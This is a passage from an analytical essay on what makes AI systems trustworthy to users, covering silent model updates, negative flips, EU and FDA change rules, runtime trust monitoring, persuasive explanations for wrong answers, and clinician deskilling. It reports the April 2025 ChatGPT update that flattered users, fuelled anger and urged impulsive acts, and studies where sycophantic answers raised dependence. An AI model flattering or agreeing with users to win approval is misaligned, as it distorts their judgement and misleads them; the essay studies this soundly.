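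Craig's account helps to explain why both uses of the word seem natural. Craig begins with an informant who is good for one inquirer, then asks what happens when people start recommending informants to one another. A recommendation is useful only if the informant also suits the person who receives it. As recommendations spread, the concept becomes less tied to any one inquirer, until it refers to someone who would be a good informant whatever the inquirer's circumstances. Kusch and McKenna suggest that these stages coexist today as different kinds of situation. A hospital choosing an assistant for two hundred doctors needs one that would suit almost any of them, while a doctor treating a patient needs to know whether she can rely on the answer she has just been given.

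The choice of word still affects how people look for faults. If trustworthiness belongs to the system, a good test result seems to complete the assessment, and whatever goes wrong in the surgery looks like misuse. A manufacturer could encourage this by stating in small print that the assistant is only for users with training in dermatology, then selling it to every general practice in the country. The relational account includes the actual buyers in the assessment, but a manufacturer could use it to blame a dangerous product on its relationship with a badly run clinic. The dispositional version, with an honest description of who will use the system and how much time they will have, guards against both problems better than either label alone. It also requires someone to check that the description remains true.

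### Relative to a user, but not up to her

On the relational view, whether a system is trustworthy depends on who is using it, but not on that user's opinion of it. Similarly, whether a shoe fits depends on whose foot is in it, but the wearer can be wrong about the fit. Critics may object that the view makes trustworthiness subjective, but it does not imply that a system deserves trust whenever its user feels that it does.

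A user can be just as wrong about her grounds for trusting an AI system. A lawyer who sees a real case cited beside a claim may feel that she has enough support for it, even if the case does not support the claim. If feeling justified were enough, we could not describe her mistake. Karnatak and colleagues call this misinformed deference, and distinguish it from uninformed deference, in which people accept an answer because that is easiest. They consider misinformed deference especially damaging because it affects conscientious users, who pay attention to the signs of reliability on the screen and are misled by them.

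Karnatak and colleagues also don't let a user make a system trustworthy by asking less of it, as she can in Schlicker and colleagues' model. They require thresholds to match the risks, the users and the institutional consequences. They admit that they have no scoring rubric and that deciding what counts as adequate will often take judgement, so two careful assessors might disagree about whether the doctor's ten minutes are enough. This vagueness is a weakness in a framework meant to guide evaluation, but Simion and Kelp's account shares it, since a system counts as trustworthy there if it comes "close enough" to the maximum.

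The charge has more force against Amugongo and colleagues, who describe trustworthiness as a relation that people "do or experience". If only the experience mattered, a company could make a poor product trustworthy by hiring charming people to visit the communities that used it. But their principle of integrity also requires a developer's actions to match its words. A community that enjoyed the visits could still be wrong about whether the company's actions meet that requirement, so the experience alone can't make the product trustworthy.

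## What happens to justified trust when the system changes

Suppose the doctor has used the assistant for a year. She has followed up enough patients to know which recommendations to question, so she has much better grounds for trusting it than she had at first. But her experience is of past versions, and the manufacturer updates the assistant several times a year without changing how the screen looks. An update could leave her with poor grounds for relying on it, although nothing about her has changed.

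### How deployed systems change

Developers retrain systems mainly because the world changes and no longer matches the original training data. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes three ways to retrain. In conventional updating, the developer retrains now and then, when users report a problem or an occasional audit finds one. In dynamic updating, the developer monitors performance all the time but still releases separate updates. In continuous updating, new data routinely flows back into the model, so the users' own cases help to change it. Users see none of this unless someone tells them. Developers cannot easily predict the effect of an update, since adding a little data, or presenting the same data in a different order, can produce a noticeably different model.

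The ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows how a change to a system can go wrong. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle.

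Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead based on the users' approval. A defender of the system-internal account can fairly reply that sycophancy was a property of the model and that better testing would have found it. OpenAI drew much the same lesson and began adding tests for sycophancy. The case is more awkward for anyone who judges the relation between users and a system by how much users like it.

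A developer can also replace a model outright. Users can see this if they choose a model by name, but a company that builds its product on someone else's model may switch models without telling its users. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, asked two versions of Qwen, a family of openly available language models, for the loudest animal on Earth. Version 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, and version 3 chose the howler monkey.

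Changing a model's instructions is quicker than either. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message, to limit the sycophancy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a daily user could have dealt with the old version, the new version, the new version with altered instructions, and then the old version again, all under the same name.

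Users cause some changes themselves, as when a chatbot with memory stores information from their conversations and draws on it in later ones. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. Even users who can read what a chatbot has stored about them will struggle to tell how much it affects a given answer. Memory also complicates testing, because an evaluator who opens a new account is testing the chatbot without the stored information that can affect its answers to long-standing users.

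A system's performance can also change while its software stays the same. Hatherley imagines a hospital that replaces its patient-record software, so that a diagnostic model receives the same information in a different format. In another of Hatherley's examples, a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many more people to see a doctor about a rare condition. The doctor may see the cause of such a change, such as the practice's new camera, without realising that it affects the assistant, and the manufacturer may be unaware of both.

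Copies of the same system can also come to behave differently. If two hospitals each retrain a diagnostic system on data from their own patients, a doctor who works at both may enter the same patient details at each and get different diagnoses.

### Experience of an earlier version

Hatherley calls the resulting problem update opacity. It occurs when even expert users cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input. Ordinary explanations do not help, because they describe only how the current version reached its answer.

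One objection is that people and the committees that write medical guidelines also change their minds, and nobody thinks it unreasonable to trust them for that reason. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain what changed her mind. A chatbot can also offer an explanation, but the current version ordinarily has no access to how its predecessor reached a verdict, so its explanation would be largely guesswork. The objection still has some force, because human institutions don't always explain their changes either. Hatherley notes that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and many doctors became confused and distrustful.

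*Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025), an opinion paper on medical AI, argues that trust should be a continuing process because AI systems often change invisibly. This seems right, but the paper's claim that silent changes erode trust is more doubtful. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. For a doctor's patients, this is usually more dangerous than lost trust, because a doctor who has lost trust will at least check again.

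The doctor's case also shows a gap between Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust and their test for it. The definition concerns what causes the trust, while the test is whether the trust would change if the system's trustworthiness did. The doctor may trust the assistant because it has given good recommendations for a year, and so because of its real merits, but trust it just as much after an update removes those merits. Her trust then seems to meet the definition but fail the test.

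### When a changed system is still the same system

A doctor who says she has trusted "the assistant" for a year assumes that it has been the same assistant throughout. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario offers a theory of when such an assumption is true. The theory builds on the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas's idea that an artefact's identity depends on what it does and how its parts work together to do it, so two artefacts made of different parts can count as the same.

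Ferrario first sorts AI systems by their techno-function, the technical task their designers intend them to do, expressed in the form "predict, recognise or generate X using Y". The doctor's assistant, for example, predicts diagnoses using photographs and short histories. Each system also has a trustworthiness profile, the set of contracts it must fulfil, such as an accuracy of at least 90% or a false-positive rate of no more than 7.5% in any demographic group. A function τ(t) gives the system's level of trustworthiness at time t, which depends on how well it is fulfilling those contracts.

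Ferrario illustrates τ with a toy system whose only contract concerns accuracy:

- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy at t is at least 0.9
- τ(t) = 0.5 if accuracy at t is at least 0.7 but below 0.9
- τ(t) = 0 otherwise

The synchronic criterion says when two systems x and y, of the same kind φ, are identical at one time:

x(t) =ᵩ y(t) if and only if x(t) and y(t) are both of kind φ, they have equal trustworthiness profiles, and τ_x(t) = τ_y(t).

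The diachronic criterion says when one system persists from one time to another:

x(t₁) =ᵩ x(t₂) if and only if x(t₁) and x(t₂) are both of kind φ, they have equal trustworthiness profiles, and τ_x(t₁) = τ_x(t₂).

Both criteria apply only from the date of deployment, and Ferrario assumes that x and y went into use at the same time. (Two copies of the assistant installed a week apart would therefore fall outside the definition, which seems an unnecessary restriction.)

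Judging whether AI systems are identical by their trustworthiness gives some surprising results. Two parcel-sorting machines that run different deep learning models are identical as sorting robots as long as their levels of trustworthiness match. Two copies of a fracture detector stop being identical when one hospital retrains its copy carefully and the other neglects its own. A chatbot that a company adapts for a second country, with a new contract on user safety, is a different system from the original, even if both run on the same infrastructure.

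The theory makes identity depend heavily on where the levels begin and end. Under the toy function, a system that improves from 85% to 95% accuracy ceases to exist, as does one that declines from 95% to 85%, while one that declines from 89% to 71% survives. Ferrario replies to a similar worry that designers can define τ so that small fluctuations don't change it, but this doesn't help with the improved system, which users would ordinarily describe as the same system performing better.

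The diachronic formula also conflicts with one of Ferrario's examples. A bug lowers the level of a fitness app, and engineers then replace its model and restore the original level. Ferrario concludes that the app did not persist, so the marketing team may have grounds to sell it as new. But the formula compares only two moments, and the profile and level are the same before the bug and after the repair, so by the formula it is the same app. Ferrario's commentary mentions a continuous path between the two moments, which might rule this out, but the formula does not include that condition.

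Whatever the right account of identity, the doctor still needs to know whether she can keep using the assistant as she did before. An invented example shows that the answer can be no even when the system has become more accurate and is still the same system by Ferrario's criterion.

### A more accurate assistant and more missed errors

Suppose the assistant assesses 1,000 moles, 200 of which are partly covered by hair. The old version gets 100 wrong, all of them hair-covered. The doctor discovered this months ago, so she always checks the hair-covered moles with her dermatology-trained colleague and corrects every error. She has learned not to check the other 800. The new version gets only 70 wrong, but 50 of those are among the 800 she no longer checks. The other 20 are hair-covered moles that the old version also got wrong.

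| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 moles she checks | 100 | 20 |
| Errors among the 800 she does not check | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| τ, on the toy function | 1 | 1 |
| Uncaught errors | 0 | 50 |

The techno-function, profile and level are unchanged, so by the diachronic criterion the doctor still has the same assistant. Its accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, but the doctor and the assistant together now get 950 of the 1,000 cases right, when they used to get all of them right.

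Someone who thinks trustworthiness lies in the system alone can say that the new version is more trustworthy and that the doctor's habits are out of date. This is partly right, because a doctor who checked every mole and caught every error would have 70 errors to correct instead of 100. Our doctor may also do better than before once she learns where the new errors fall, but she has to learn this first, perhaps from patients who come back with melanomas. If the manufacturer releases another version every few months, she may never catch up.

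A defender of the view that trustworthiness lies in the system alone can also add the missing fact to the system's profile. The new version would violate a contract requiring almost no errors on moles without hair, because accuracy on those 800 cases fell from 100% to 93.75%. Testers could then detect the fault before release. This is a good remedy, and it shows that the 50 errors can be described without referring to the user. But it is difficult to know that this contract matters, because its importance depends on what this doctor learned from the old version. A doctor who had learned to check something else would need a different contract.

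### Research on compatible updates

The problem is not new. In 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with a user's earlier experience. They define the compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

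C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In the example, the old version judged 900 moles correctly and the new one judges 850 of those correctly, so C is 850/900, or about 94%. Bansal and colleagues found that the usual training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. According to Hatherley, they also showed that an update can sharply reduce the joint performance of people and AI, which recovers only as users learn how the new version behaves.

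Their remedy was to change the training objective to penalise new errors more heavily, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Suppose the manufacturer could instead release a version that errs in 85 cases, all among the hair-covered moles. It would be 91.5% accurate, compared with 93% for the other update, but the doctor would catch every error. A hospital that compared the two versions on accuracy alone would choose the one that is worse for her.

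The score is limited because it counts every case the old version got right as one where the user has learned to rely on it. If the 50 new errors had fallen among hair-covered moles that the old version judged correctly, C would still be about 94%, but the doctor would have caught all of them. Compatibility compares two versions of a system, so it matters to a user only to the extent that it matches what she has learned.

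Later researchers mostly studied the new errors themselves. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a "negative flip", a term that *FlipGuard* (2024) traces to 2021 research on image classification. *FlipGuard* addresses the problem in training on human preferences. *MUSCLE* (2024) found many negative flips when developers updated the base models underneath language applications, and proposed training an adapter, a small addition to the new model that keeps it closer to the old one.

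Sheng and Lu asked whether anyone could predict negative flips once the new version is in use. They compared old and new versions of openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, mainly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 of the analysed problems, and each new version failed on 17 to 40 of those. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, it more often helped to compare the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same answer. No sign worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely did better than the best one alone.

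These models were small compared with the leading systems of 2026, so the rates may not apply to those systems. The findings suggest a remedy, which Sheng and Lu tried in a simple form. The manufacturer keeps the old version running and sends it the cases where the new one looks likely to have introduced an error. If a perfect warning sign picked out the 50 new errors in the example, only 20 errors would remain, and the doctor would catch them all. In practice the signs are far from perfect, and they require access to the inner workings of both models, so the doctor could not apply them herself.

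### What regulators approve in advance

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, June 2026) describes how European and American rules deal with planned changes. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it and must monitor it afterwards. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

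The US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical software that uses machine learning centres on a Predetermined Change Control Plan. In this plan, the manufacturer states in advance what kinds of change it expects to make and how it will make them while keeping the software safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors how the software performs in use.

Both sets of rules let a manufacturer improve a system without seeking fresh approval each time, which is sensible for software that would otherwise go out of date. They mainly require the system to stay within limits already assessed. The update in the example would probably pass, since the assistant has the same purpose and still exceeds its promised 90%. *Update Opacity* argues more generally that an update can change how users ought to rely on a system even if the system remains fully compliant.

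Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with an invented system for stroke triage. A firmware upgrade changes the output of a hospital network's CT scanners, so the provider retrains the system on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly, and the system stays at its highest level of trustworthiness. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations change for some borderline cases between treatment and transfer. The physicians have only seconds to look at the screen, and they are relying on eight months' experience with the system as it behaved before the retraining.

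### Which updates to tell users about

Ferrario and Hatherley don't think that providers should announce every change, because busy users would soon ignore the announcements. They propose a threshold. Let m(t) be the list of measurements that make up the system's profile at time t, let t₀ be the date of deployment, and let Δ measure how far apart two such lists are. The provider should disclose the update made at time tᵢ if

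Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. The rule applies to changes within one level of trustworthiness, since a change of level already calls for stronger action.

The rule is only as good as the measurements. If the profile of the doctor's assistant records nothing except overall accuracy, the distance between the two versions is 0.03, and a threshold of 0.05 would produce no notice. Suppose instead that it records accuracy separately for moles with and without hair. The first figure rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second falls from 1 to 0.9375. Adding the two differences gives about 0.46, well over the threshold. Most of that comes from the improvement, so the notice would also have to tell the doctor what had become worse. (Ferrario and Hatherley allow Δ to give more weight to declines.)

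If the aim is to protect what users have learned, it would be better to compare each update with the version they know than with the version first deployed. Suppose the provider releases a very different version, users spend six months getting used to it, and the provider then restores the original. A rule that measures change from the original version would require no notice, although the users' habits would be wrong again.

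Ferrario and Hatherley suggest showing emergency physicians a short banner on the triage screen, saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with a fuller comparison one tap away. Auditors would get a detailed record. Hatherley had earlier discussed "update cards" listing changes in a model's performance, training data and biases, but doubted they would help much, because they describe a model's general characteristics without explaining why it reasons differently, and because nobody could keep them up to date for a system that changes every other day. Hatherley thinks that, until something better exists, simpler models whose reasoning users can follow may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions.

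After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that merely telling users about an update can help restore their trust after a failure. If the new version is no better, users could regain trust they were right to withdraw, so explaining the limitations matters more than announcing the update.

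### Watching the system while it runs

Another approach is to keep checking a system after release instead of relying on an earlier assessment. Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, call this continuous trust and contrast it with trust by design, in which someone proves in advance that software meets its specification. Such a proof cannot guarantee that an organisation will behave correctly, because people break rules and machines malfunction.

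Their proposal compares events in the world, observations of those events, and a formal model of how the process should go. In their example, a shop's refund department has four rules. Only Eve and Bob may decide claims about hats, nobody may decide their own claim, a claim may change hands at most once, and every claim must end in approval or rejection. As a claim proceeds, the shop passes its records to outsiders, who check them against the model. If Leo decides a claim about a hat, or Bob decides his own claim, the observed process doesn't match any process the model allows.

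Fettke and Reisig say that an observer can detect any process that violates these rules. That requires complete and accurate records, and their own classification includes processes that no one observes. They have not yet built tools for this or tried the idea with users. It would suit some parts of the doctor's work, since a monitor could detect that urgent referrals have been going out without a doctor's approval since the last update. It would miss the 50 new errors, because a diagnosis can be wrong even when every step of the procedure was followed correctly.

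Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, monitor the user as well as the system. Their testbed, a chatbot, keeps two scores between 0 and 1: H estimates how much the user trusts the chatbot, and M estimates how trustworthy it is. The gap is

Δ = H − M

A large positive gap means too much trust, and a large negative gap means too little. When the gap passes a threshold, the user sees a warning, and the chatbot may also receive an instruction to correct or explain its answer.

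Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, producing 144 recorded steps. Without telling them, observers sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers and lowered M accordingly. In 16 of 25 such cases, the user's trust score, H, did not change, even though the screen displayed the estimates. Among financial non-experts, trust rose slightly on average after a flaw. A standard warning to verify the output had little effect by itself. It appeared alone 26 times to users who trusted too much, and H stayed the same 21 of those times.

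Corrections narrowed the gap in all 6 cases of excessive trust, while explanations that only added information did so in 1 of 4. The gap narrowed after corrections mainly because observers counted a correction as evidence of trustworthiness, which automatically raised M, their score for the chatbot, and brought it closer to H. In 3 of the 6 cases, the user's trust rose as well. The figures do not show that users became better at judging the chatbot.

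Ding and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their design. They took the starting value of M, 0.925, from the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. Users' starting scores averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began with users classified as trusting too little. They set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, yet those tasks triggered the fewest interventions. Their policy was to give explanations to users who trusted too much, although explanations that only added information tended to raise trust further.

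The study had few participants, and observers chose when to intervene, so it cannot establish what caused users' trust to change. It also tested flaws within a single session, not updates to a system that people had used for months. Long experience with a system might help a doctor notice a problem sooner, or it might make her more confident that there is no problem. Still, the standard warning had only a weak effect, which is a reason to test update notices on users before relying on them. A banner that names the affected patients gives a doctor more to act on than a general reminder that the system can make mistakes, but neither *CRiDiT* nor *Update Opacity* tested whether she would act on it.

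## Whether users keep the ability to interpret and evaluate

On the relational account, the doctor has to understand what the assistant recommends and judge whether the recommendation is sound. Using the assistant every day might weaken both abilities. If it does, the assistant could become less trustworthy for her even if the manufacturer never changes it.

### Two abilities, and how each could decline

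Interpreting an output means knowing what it claims and on what basis. A doctor who takes "low risk of melanoma" to mean that the patient can stop watching the mole has misinterpreted the recommendation, even if it is correct. Evaluating means telling good outputs from bad better than chance. A rough measure is the share of correct outputs a user accepts minus the share of incorrect ones she accepts. The doctor's colleague, who trained in dermatology, accepts all of the assistant's correct recommendations and a third of its errors, so she scores about 0.67. The doctor accepts everything and scores 0, as would someone who rejected everything.

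Lack of practice is the obvious threat to both abilities. A doctor who sees the assistant's answer before examining the mole is confirming a diagnosis rather than reaching one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled less far across colonoscopy videos when software marked possible polyps. People who search less may get worse at it over time.

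Fluent wording could affect the doctor's judgement in a different way. If an explanation reads like an expert's, she may treat the quality of the prose as evidence for the conclusion. If the answers fit what she already thinks, she never meets the disagreement that would have made her look again. In both cases, she may still have the skill to assess a mole well but not use it.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

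Explanations have mixed effects on trust, although researchers have often assumed that they increase it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that explanations can help users recognise correct outputs and can also reveal faulty ones, but the field has concentrated on helping users recognise correct outputs.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested what happens when an explanation supports a wrong answer. They showed 205 people 40 exam questions each. Every question came with an AI's answer and an explanation that a language model had written in an assigned style. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

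Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. By this measure, participants could hardly evaluate the answers when they relied on the explanation, but did much better using their own knowledge.

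The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations caused the failure. People presumably relied on the explanation when they didn't know the answer, and they might have done no better without one. The experiment does show that a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for knowing something about the subject. On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76). Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone were among the most persuasive, which is a problem because careful readers look for these signs.

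Average trust fell only slightly over the 40 questions, from about 4.9 to 4.5, and whether the previous answer had been right or wrong had no detectable effect on trust in the next. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to nearly 2 after participants had detected ten misleading explanations in a row. But they counted an explanation as detected whenever a participant rated it 3 or less, so the long runs may come largely from people who gave low ratings throughout. A fall in average trust also would not show that anyone was learning to evaluate answers. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, and a participant who grew suspicious of everything would have lowered the average without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

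The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and they rated their trust without having to act on it. A doctor reading about moles would know more and care more. But the doctor in the running case has only general training, and she most wants help with the harder moles.

### Answers that agree with the user

An answer can also mislead by agreeing with the person who asked. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined how flattering answers affect people who ask an AI about their conflicts with others. In one analysis, flattery raised people's ratings of how right they were by about 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4 points. Another analysis found smaller effects in the same directions, of about 1.0 and 0.5 points.

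The flattering answers that distorted people's judgement of their own conduct also made them trust the AI more. In the first analysis, people rated the flattering AI's response higher in quality, trusted its competence more (by about 0.4 points) and its morals more (by about 0.5 points), and said they were more likely to use it again. So user ratings would be a poor guide to trustworthiness here, as they were for the flattering version of ChatGPT.

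On the exam questions, by contrast, Fan and colleagues found that a flattering tone was usually less persuasive than a neutral one. The two results are compatible. Few people have a personal stake in an exam question, so praise for asking it is only decoration, whereas someone describing a quarrel usually has a view about who was to blame. The danger seems to lie less in compliments than in agreement about something the user already wants to believe. The doctor might be at risk if she typed "probably benign" into the patient's history and the assistant gave weight to her opinion. (Whether a model gives way when a user challenges it is a separate problem.)

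Both experiments measured how people judged the answers they were given, where harm from flattery and fluency would appear first. Neither shows that flattery leaves people less able to evaluate once they stop using the system.

### What people can do without the assistant

To find out whether the doctor has lost an ability, researchers have to test her without the assistant, and they have to compare her with something. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse:

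- **Tool-removal cost** is how much better people do now with the tool than without it.
- **The epistemic transfer effect** is how well people who practised with the tool later do on new cases without it, minus how well people who spent the time differently do on the same cases.

Suppose the doctor assesses 95 moles in 100 correctly with the assistant and 80 without it. Removing the assistant lowers her score by 15 points, but that may only mean that the assistant is good. If similar doctors who never had it also get 80, the transfer effect is zero and she has lost nothing. If they get 88, the effect is −8 points. Even then, she may be no worse than she was a year ago, because the others may have improved through practice while she did not.

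The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou summarises. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps, and afterwards used it in only some procedures. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

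That is a large fall for three months, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for measured differences between the patients. But they did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument. If they had begun to hurry, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they were no worse at recognising them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in this study.

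*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | During | After |
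|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did better with the software than before it, but once it was removed, their performance was not detectably different from what it had been at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since they were still using the software in other procedures when the researchers measured their performance. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third study, is also reassuring.

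The Norwegian result is less reassuring about experienced doctors than it looks, because the software did not help them find more polyps and they may never have come to depend on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, and the results for both groups are uncertain enough that a moderate decline cannot be ruled out. Trattner warns that failing to detect a difference does not prove there was none.

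Colonoscopists look for polyps themselves, whereas chatbot users mostly judge claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study closer to chatbot use, in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

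The chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points. On new items immediately after the discussions, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. But at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that may be due to chance. They seem to have recovered at least partly between sessions, which fits tiredness or reduced effort better than a lasting loss of skill. The study had no comparison group without AI, so some of the decline may have come from taking part in a repetitive study. Still, there was no sign that weeks of discussing evidence with a chatbot had made anyone better at judging the news.

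### Skill, effort or motivation

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with comparison groups, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 participants in total. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could ask it for the answers, while the other worked without AI. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone attempted three more problems unaided. The sessions took about 15 minutes. Participants could skip problems and lost no money for wrong answers.

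The group that had used AI did worse in every experiment. Since the researchers recorded both correct answers and skips, we can split each gap into the part that comes from giving up and the part that comes from getting the answer wrong:

| Experiment | Correct, earlier AI use | Correct, no AI | Gap | Extra skips | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 17 points | 9 | 8 |
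| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 6 points | 3 | 3 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 13 points | 7 | 6 |

About half of each gap comes from people who didn't try or gave up, though in the second experiment the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The second row is more reliable than the first because of how the first experiment screened participants. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers.

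The wrong answers are more likely to reflect missed practice, and perhaps less careful work, than knowledge of fractions lost in a quarter of an hour. The other group had just worked through the earlier problems themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. They tested people immediately, so they do not know how long the effect lasts.

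Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that developers learned less about a new programming library when they had AI help. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with the library, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The quiz involved reading code to say what it does, which is a form of interpreting, and debugging, which is a form of evaluating. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was largest on the debugging questions.

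These developers had not lost an ability, since none of them had known the library beforehand. This may matter more for a trainee than for the experienced doctor, whose judgement might weaken but was already formed. A trainee who learns to assess moles with the assistant always at hand might never acquire that judgement.

The few longer studies mostly concern students. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (not the Fan who studied misleading explanations), reports a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, with data extending nearly three years past the release of ChatGPT, and concluded that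 students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Poor learning can evidently last, but there is much less evidence that people lose skills they already had, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results.

### When assistance leaves people better off

Some experiments found instead that access to AI improved people's performance. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

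The results seem to have differed because participants in the second trial did the work themselves and the AI commented on it. Bastani and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model in a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with a group without AI, students who could ask GPT-4 for anything did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse in the later exam. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice sessions and not detectably worse in the exam.

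Differences in how people chose to use an assistant support the same conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had mainly asked for answers later got 65% of the problems right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the assistant. Average quiz scores were between 65% and 86% for the three that involved asking for explanations or thinking about concepts, and between 24% and 39% for the other three. These comparisons are weaker than the randomised ones, because people who ask for hints may be more curious or diligent to begin with. Shen and Tamkin's AI group also had only 26 developers, so each way of working describes only a few people.

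Explanations can help people learn, although they are an unreliable way to detect errors. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which contrastive explanations, which give reasons why one option is better than another, improved people's unaided performance more than one-sided explanations did. The test came immediately afterwards, so it is only weak evidence about whether the improvement lasts.

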